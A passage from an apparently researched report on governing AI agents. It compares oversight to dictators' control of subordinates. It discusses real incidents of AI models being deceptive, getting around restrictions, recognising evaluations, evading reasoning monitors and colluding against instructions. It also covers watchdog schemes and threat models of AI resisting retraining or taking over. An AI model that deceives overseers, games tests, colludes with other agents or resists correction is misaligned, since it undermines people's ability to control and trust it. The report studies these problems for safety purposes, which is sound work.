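Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the search would miss. A search that catches only 70% of serious incidents would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also designed the search after learning about these four, so they were easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident would be. The experiments on correlated errors give some reason to worry about having Claude judge other Claude models, as it did here.

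Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system for its testing environments that can stop an action before it takes effect, which searching old transcripts cannot do. An automated classifier checks for attempts to get out of the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The program therefore makes and enforces the first decision, and the person becomes involved only afterwards. False alarms do little harm in this setting, because the worst result is usually a wasted test. Ending a customer's task by mistake would do more harm, so a company may have to accept a less sensitive monitor for customers' tasks.

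A low rate of flagged behaviour can still mean many cases when a model produces many responses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000. A rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million responses.

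These rates also leave out whatever the monitors missed. The monitors found no long-term strategic deception, but that is probably the behaviour they were least likely to recognise. A count of zero is much stronger evidence when the violation is easy to check, such as a connection to a forbidden address.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

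In this case, an institution stopped a very capable system. The decision-makers needed a standard, test results they trusted, and the power to withhold a product, and they gave up revenue in a competitive market. Enforcement was easier than in most of this report's cases because the model was not yet on sale and no customer depended on it. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

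The next model made the tests look less trustworthy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that the model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) that the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

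A model that misbehaves more often can look better in testing if it is better at recognising tests. In a hypothetical case, one model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so testers see a rate of 2%. Its successor misbehaves in 6% of real tasks but recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so testers see a rate of 1.2%.

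There is no proof that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Comparing its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use is one way to check, so monitoring after release becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness undermines the decision about GPT-6.1 less. A model that hid its faults from the testers would have passed, so a failed test is still informative. Internal tests are therefore better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. They can also mislead a company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the company may end up selecting a model that is good at recognising tests.

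### Proposals for outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these decisions about their own models. As of early December 2026, several proposals in the United States would give outsiders a role in such decisions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

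Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). An earlier bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress was weaker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | Government could block dangerous models | Not law |
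| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | Advanced models would need approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Government could block risky training | Outline only |
| Anthropic's earlier bill | Evaluators would need no licence | Government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, under revision |

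The proposals differ most in who has to prove what. If a model needs approval, the developer has to persuade the regulator, much as authors now have to persuade the STOC committee. If the government has to convince a court that a catastrophe is imminent, any doubt counts in favour of release. A weak overseer will often be unsure, so the second arrangement would seldom stop a model whose dangers are hard to prove.

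Approval before release would also have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, because the incidents Anthropic disclosed happened during testing and internal use. Evaluators inside companies could see that activity, but they would be in the same position as Tirole's engineer, so the government might have to rotate them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

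Regulators already have some powers over AI companies. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Subpoenas let officials demand documents after something has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act is law, but an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

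### What selective disclosure hides

Outsiders learn about an incident inside an AI company only if the company looks for it, recognises it and decides to publish it. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, finds half of them and publishes all it finds. Another has 40, finds a tenth of them and publishes half of those. The public will hear about 10 incidents at the first company and 2 at the second, and may well conclude that the second is safer.

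Anthropic supplied most of the evidence about the incidents described here, which reflects its willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others. Its reports also leave things out. In October, it withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail it gave, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check whether the harm really was minimal.

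An independent reviewer can correct some of this. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would act against its wishes, together with a review by METR. A reviewer is most useful when it can choose which records to see. Anthropic, not METR, found the January incident, and it did so because it had to assemble records for someone else.

Penalties can make disclosure worse, because if regulators mainly investigate the incidents that companies admit to, a company can avoid investigation by searching less thoroughly. Mandatory reporting would require companies to disclose the incidents they know about, but not to search 481 million transcripts for others. A regulator would also have to require the search or do it itself.

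## Where the comparison between rulers and AI overseers holds and where it breaks

Rulers who could not outfight or outthink their subordinates set rival services against each other, rewarded informers, paid for loyalty, and replaced people they no longer trusted. People who oversee AI agents can try a version of each.

| Ruler's method | Version for AI agents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
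| Rival security services | Models with different training check one another | The models not making common cause |
| Informers rewarded for true reports | Watchdog models earn a reward for proving a violation | People being able to judge the proof |
| Payments for loyalty | Computing power, money or property for agents that cooperate | The agent wanting something people can give or withhold |
| Replacing subordinates | Shutting a model down, retraining it or switching to another | Good conduct protecting an agent from replacement |

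Replacement is the easiest of these for an AI company, but it may do little for loyalty. In selectorate theory, the threat of losing their place keeps supporters loyal only if loyal supporters get to stay. AI companies retire a model once they have a better one, however well it behaved. In the earlier example, 10 supporters out of 1,000 cost the ruler about $101 a year. If he and any successor also dropped half of their supporters at random every year, a place would be worth less, and the cost would rise to about $555. If they dropped everyone every year, even the whole $1,000 would not be enough to keep supporters loyal.

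### Watchdogs and workers

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows most openly from rulers' methods. It discusses how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an appendix on coup-proofing proposes an AI police force whose "watchdogs" monitor the AI "workers" and each other. A watchdog receives a reward for convincingly showing that another system attempted something unacceptable, and a penalty for making an invalid or unjustified accusation.

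The police force is meant to raise the chance of detection, p. In their version of the deterrence condition, an agent behaves if

value of behaving > (1 − p) × value of success + p × value after detection.

An overseer can therefore also make good behaviour pay better, make the consequences of detection worse, or make success worth less.

According to Clymer and colleagues, coup-proofing requires the developer to understand the systems' incentives well enough to model them, and to be able to predict whether the systems will coordinate to cause harm. One way to meet the first requirement is to train a system to maximise a number that it can see and the developer controls. The developer keeps the number at 0.9 while the system behaves, raises it towards 1 for good work, and sets it to 0 on catching a violation. Misbehaviour can never bring the system more than 1, so a chance of detection above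 10% is enough to deter it. A watchdog and a worker that seized control together would each gain at most 0.1 and risk losing 0.9. Rulers cannot recruit generals whose ambitions are limited in this way.

It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce a system like this. Clymer and colleagues think doing so may be easier than training a system to have good values, because the developer can use the number itself as the training reward. They would still want separate evidence that the system pursues only the number.

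The police force also has the weaknesses of Tirole's factory. It works only if people can verify the watchdogs' accusations and the watchdogs and workers don't cooperate to get higher rewards. To discourage cooperation, Clymer and colleagues would train the systems to have unrelated goals and arrange their work so that any plot needs many participants. They consider the approach practical but only moderately strong, and warn that strongly superhuman systems may evade it entirely.

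People who use AI overseers may avoid part of Greitens's coercive dilemma. A dictator who feared his spies could not let any of them combine what the others knew. Software can copy every overseer's report into a record that none of the overseers can open, although people may need another AI model to read it.

### Paying agents to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a hypothetical AI system that is at least as capable as people and has somewhat different aims from its owner's. Under current law the system is property, and its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system already expects this, so threatening to punish it has no further effect.

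One model describes a game between people and AI systems. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

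Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not reliably solve the problem. People would lose about as much from this right as the AI would gain, so the AI has reason to expect people to revoke it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then trade computing power for a cure for a disease, for example, and both sides would gain.

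If future trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 6,000, more than a successful attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If trade added 7,000 instead, a chance of just over one in six would be enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that people intend to cooperate.

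Contract rights also address the problem of making promises believable, which Myerson's leader solved by creating a court of followers who could bring him down. An AI company can promise a model anything, but the model cannot hold the company to it. A judge who enforced the contract would make the promise more believable, at least for small bargains. But no court could enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue.

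Clymer and colleagues suggest a more modest deal, in which a developer gives an AI system control of a large server after a few years of good work. Such payments lower the detection rate needed to deter violations. If a successful violation is worth 100 to the agent and detection leaves it with nothing, the required rate is 50% when the agent gets 50 for behaving, and only 10% when it gets 90. But if success is worth 10,000, even a payment of 90 leaves the required rate above 99%. No payment may be enough to deter an agent that wants to remake the world. Payment in money or computing power also gives an agent more means to do harm.

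People must also have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI system might pay people to maintain its servers because its own computing time is more valuable when spent on other work. This works only if the AI remains short of some resource that human workers don't use up.

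Trade can keep the peace only while people have something the AI systems need, and Hendrycks doubts that people will have much to offer advanced systems. He advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without a sudden takeover as AI replaces their labour and thinking. In selectorate theory's terms, people would drop out of the winning coalition.

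### What counts as a penalty

Clymer and colleagues define a system's preferences as the outcomes it intelligently pursues, whether or not it feels anything. By this definition, a penalty is an outcome the system acts to avoid. The fines in the simulated market counted as penalties because the models were told to maximise profit.

Shutdown is a penalty for an agent that must keep running to achieve its aim. But if a thousand copies are pursuing the same aim, shutting down one leaves 999 to continue. The overseer may have to threaten to shut down the whole model, which is more like disbanding a regiment than dismissing a soldier. A company that depends on the model would suffer too, so it may hesitate to carry out the threat.

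Retraining is different because it can change what the agent wants, which no ruler could do to a disloyal minister. A minister might accept a fine he disliked, but as Salib and Goldstein point out, an agent that expects retraining to remove its present aims has a reason to resist. The overseer's most powerful means of correction may therefore be the one a misaligned agent most wants to prevent.

### Why AI systems might restrain each other

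Elsner argues that states already combine different intelligences to achieve superhuman goals, so nobody needs to predict from first principles how large groups of AI agents will behave. States have principal-agent problems and illustrate instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different aims to seek the same means, such as resources. Elsner uses the liberal idea of checks and balances and Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy to explain how the preferences of a state's members constrain it, and argues that similar constraints could apply to AI systems.

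This comparison depends on the members having different preferences. Elsner also warns that new computing technology could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions. A state that needs thousands of soldiers and clerks risks some of them refusing an order, but a state that runs on a few AI models may not face that risk.

Hendrycks bases his proposal on Boehm's bands of equals. Cooperative AI systems would join forces against any system that tried to dominate the rest, forming what he calls an AI "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. He wants developers to build the means for this cooperation early because security is hard to add later, as the history of the internet shows. The arrangement fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems join forces against people.

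The followers Boehm describes were protecting themselves. The members of an AI Leviathan would have a reason to stop a rival from dominating them, but they would not automatically have a reason to protect people. They resemble Madison's officials, who guard citizens only when it serves their own ambitions.

Hendrycks recognises the problem and looks to nature for examples of unequal partnerships. Most reef-building corals shelter algae, which can pass as much as 90% of the organic material they produce to the corals. People could try to make AI systems dependent on them in a similar way, but he expects competition to favour systems that escape such dependence.

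The engineer Eric Drexler makes the best case for expecting rivalry to last. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks among competing systems. Some suggest plans, others criticise them, people choose one, specialised agents carry it out, and other systems monitor the results. He also lists conditions that affect whether such systems could successfully collude.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
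|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| The plot can survive defectors | One defector can ruin the plot |
| Systems have similar histories and aims | Systems have different histories and opposed aims |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Messages pass only through limited channels |
| Systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone |
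| Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler argues that developers already have practical reasons to create most of the conditions in the right-hand column. For example, diverse systems give better answers, and critics catch mistakes. Even a selfish system does better by staying out of a plot that is likely to fail.

His argument fits the question-answering systems he had in mind better than it fits the agents of 2026. Many of these agents work for days, keep notes and use the internet. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Developers can still create conditions that make collusion difficult, but they may have to give up some convenience or performance.

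### Powers no ruler had

A ruler could seldom test a general's loyalty safely. An overseer can offer the same temptation to 1,000 fresh copies of a model, and if none gives in, the true rate of giving in is probably below 0.3%. Copying helps the overseer here because one copy's behaviour is evidence about the others. But the result may not apply outside the tests if the model can recognise them.

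An overseer can often read what agents write to each other, an advantage over rulers, whose courtiers could conspire in whispers. But there can be too much for people to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, about 95% of them copies of one model, cooperated for days against their instructions. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and to the agents' written reasoning, but had to rely heavily on AI analysts to work through the material. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed any.

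An overseer can also control what an agent remembers. Organisations move officials around to discourage the favours that Tirole described, but an overseer of AI agents can clear their memory before every task, so they cannot repay old favours.

Agents that forget are also harder to reward for loyalty, because a promise they don't remember can't motivate them. For AI advisers, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers instead preserve the advisers' memory and internal parameters, so that people could later judge the advice and reward or penalise the adviser. If human institutions were about to lose power, they could destroy the stored copies, which would make it harder for a hostile AI system to offer the advisers a similar reward. An overseer has to choose between preventing agents from building up alliances and enabling them to value a long-term bargain with people.

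### Conspiracies of copies

Large human conspiracies are risky because each member is a separate person who might talk. If each of 100 participants independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, the plot has only a 0.6% chance of staying secret. If the participants are instead copies of three models, and all copies of a model make the same decision, the plot has an 86% chance of staying secret.

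A plot can also grow more easily when agents share a model. AI agents inside a company may write its code, protect its computers and help train the next model. One misaligned model could use this access to make its successors share its aims. Models from several companies could then negotiate as a handful of factions, and people often reach agreements in groups of that size.

This objection undermines the ruler models' assumptions that subordinates are rivals and find it hard to act together. If copies of an AI don't care which of them gets a place, fear of exclusion won't keep them loyal. Salib and Goldstein accept that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as one decision-maker. They would deny AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because easy cooperation among many copies could remove the incentives for peace.

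Copies may not be so united in practice. Goedecke's *Help peer* discusses an agent in the OpenAI incident that hesitated to help another because doing so would not benefit its own task, then reasoned that helping the group might be useful later. He concludes that current models bargain for their own ends and do not treat other copies' tasks as their own. The agents also came to suspect an impostor among them.

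Goedecke's interpretation is plausible for that agent, but Wijk and colleagues describe other agents that risked failing their own tasks for the good of the group. They also found a general inclination to help peers. Rulers had to worry about self-interested cooperation too, so learning that the agents had selfish reasons shouldn't reassure an overseer much.

Another reply is that AI systems would have reasons to fear each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually cooperate, avoid conflict or ignore one another. AI systems that helped overthrow people would then have to live with partners that had just betrayed an ally. AI systems may also get better at coordinating gradually, in which case people could see small conspiracies fail before a large one became possible.

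But rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Hernán Cortés fought a rival Spanish force while conquering the Aztec Empire, and Spaniards fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru, yet the Spanish won in both places. People could be especially weak if they still owned most of the wealth but did little useful work and had no force of their own. Rivalry helps the overseer only if at least one faction gains more by siding with people than by joining the other factions.

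Gradual improvement helps only if people notice the early attempts and respond to them. The OpenAI incident was an unusually visible warning, but understanding it still took days of work by outside investigators and a great deal of AI analysis.

### Failure without a conspiracy

Checks can also fail without collusion. Suppose a watchdog gains 10 points when people accept its accusation and loses 10 when they reject it. It will make an accusation only if it thinks people are more likely than not to accept it. If a violation is so subtle that people would accept the evidence only 20% of the time, the watchdog will keep quiet, and so will its rivals, because they face the same judges.

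The overseer could raise the reward to 90 points, so that an accusation with a 20% chance of acceptance is worth making. But then any false accusation with more than a 10% chance of fooling people is also worth making. The scheme therefore works only if people can check accusations well enough to accept true ones noticeably more often than false ones.

Most of the ruler models assume that someone on the ruler's side eventually learns enough to react. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler finds out that his vizier lied if the ruler survives, and in Myerson's, courtiers can understand each other's complaints. An honest AI watchdog with an accurate suspicion may be unable to explain it to people at all. Incomprehension is therefore a more serious objection than collusion, because more rivalry among AIs doesn't fix it.

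The same difficulty would arise if a model offered to expose the others in return for payment. Every other model could accuse it of lying and ask for payment too. People would have to identify the honest one before they could reward it.

The overseer's best response is to demand evidence that people or simple programs can check. The overseer can refuse to delegate tasks for which no such evidence is possible, but competitors may delegate them anyway.

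### When every check rests on one ability

The philosopher John Rawls thought that political power should be justifiable to citizens in terms they can accept, which requires that they can follow the justification. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) finds similar requirements in several other theories of government. Rost argues that these theories assume cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and the people they govern think in roughly similar ways and at similar levels. The theories left this assumption unstated because it has always been true.

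The effect of losing it is clearest in Rost's example of central banks. Legislators hold a central bank to account by reading its published minutes, questioning its officials and replacing its leaders. One of these checks can be weak while the others work. Even if a bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still see whether it has met its inflation target and replace its leaders if it hasn't.

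Rost calls a capability gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the agent's performance for themselves. They can then make little sense of the minutes, cannot evaluate the answers to their questions, and don't know when to replace anyone. All three checks fail together, as monitors do when they share a blind spot.

Rost makes a similar point about dictators in the Roman Republic, who received emergency powers for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. He was more powerful than the people who appointed him, but they could see what he was doing and punish him for overstaying.

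Rost considers a single superintelligent system with limited constitutional authority over people, whereas this report asks how people can govern AI agents. Some of the objections are weaker here. An agent that writes software for a company doesn't have to justify its authority to citizens, because it has no formal authority over them. But if people approve whatever it recommends because they can't evaluate the recommendations, it gains what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and those objections apply again.

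The argument about checks failing together applies to both cases because it concerns only the overseer's ability to judge. Turning off an agent doesn't require understanding it, but knowing when to turn it off may. Rost also says that several superintelligent systems checking one another would change the analysis by removing the single point of failure. That would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the watchdog that can't explain itself.

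The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which programs could check although nobody could read all of it, suggests a limit to Rost's argument. People can govern work they don't understand if they understand the standard it must meet and trust the checker. Rost similarly suggests that people confine an AI system's authority to areas where they can assess the outcomes. But much of what rulers ask of ministers, and of what people will want from AI agents, has no standard that can be checked in this way.

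### What surviving dictators prove

Francisco Franco and Hafez al-Assad both held power until they died of natural causes. Yet a common argument that advanced AI will end in disaster also seems to imply that no dictator can survive. Dictators depend on large organisations that pursue goals and keep facing new situations, and fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty, so by the same reasoning rebellion should be inevitable. Since some dictators are never overthrown, the argument about AI may be wrong too.

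This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it is little help in estimating how likely disaster is. Coups and rebellions are common, and they tend to replace one dictator with another, so a dictatorship can outlast many dictators who wanted to stay in office.

A ruler's survival is also a lower standard than humanity needs. A dictator may be content to share power with his inner circle and accept a small yearly risk of a coup in exchange for luxury. If that risk is 2% a year, he has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, which may be all he wants, but humanity would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Foreign powers could also rescue Mobutu when his army failed, while humanity would have no one outside it to turn to.

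The evidence from dictators covers only modest capability gaps, because a dictator's subjects are about as intelligent as he is, and some are slightly smarter. Dictators' ability to control many slightly smarter people gives some reason for optimism about controlling a large population of slightly superhuman AI agents, particularly if overseers can restrict how the agents interact. It gives much less reason for optimism about agents that no person can understand.

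Rapid change could make even a favourable historical record misleading. Many past wars and coups followed changes in technology or the economy. If AI compresses a century of such change into a few years, a political arrangement that used to last decades may not last long.

### Borrowing from repression

Dictators developed many of these methods to rule people who had a right to remove them. Whether using the methods on AI systems is wrong depends partly on whether the systems have interests that matter morally. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that controlling a system through its reward number may raise ethical concerns but do not discuss them.

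Salib and Goldstein accept that the welfare of AI systems may eventually matter. They would withhold from AI some rights that they agree it would be obviously wrong to deny people. It might not be wrong, for instance, to deny privacy to a system that doesn't value it. They also argue that the right to trade would protect AI systems better than rights based on guesses about what is good for them, because the systems could trade for what they want.

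Even if AI systems have no interests, methods that keep them loyal could help someone oppress people. A dictator with an obedient AI police force would no longer need officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, which is an extreme version of the danger Elsner describes. A government could guard against this by requiring several independent institutions to approve any change to what the watchdogs enforce, but this would slow its response to an agent that had found a way around the watchdogs.
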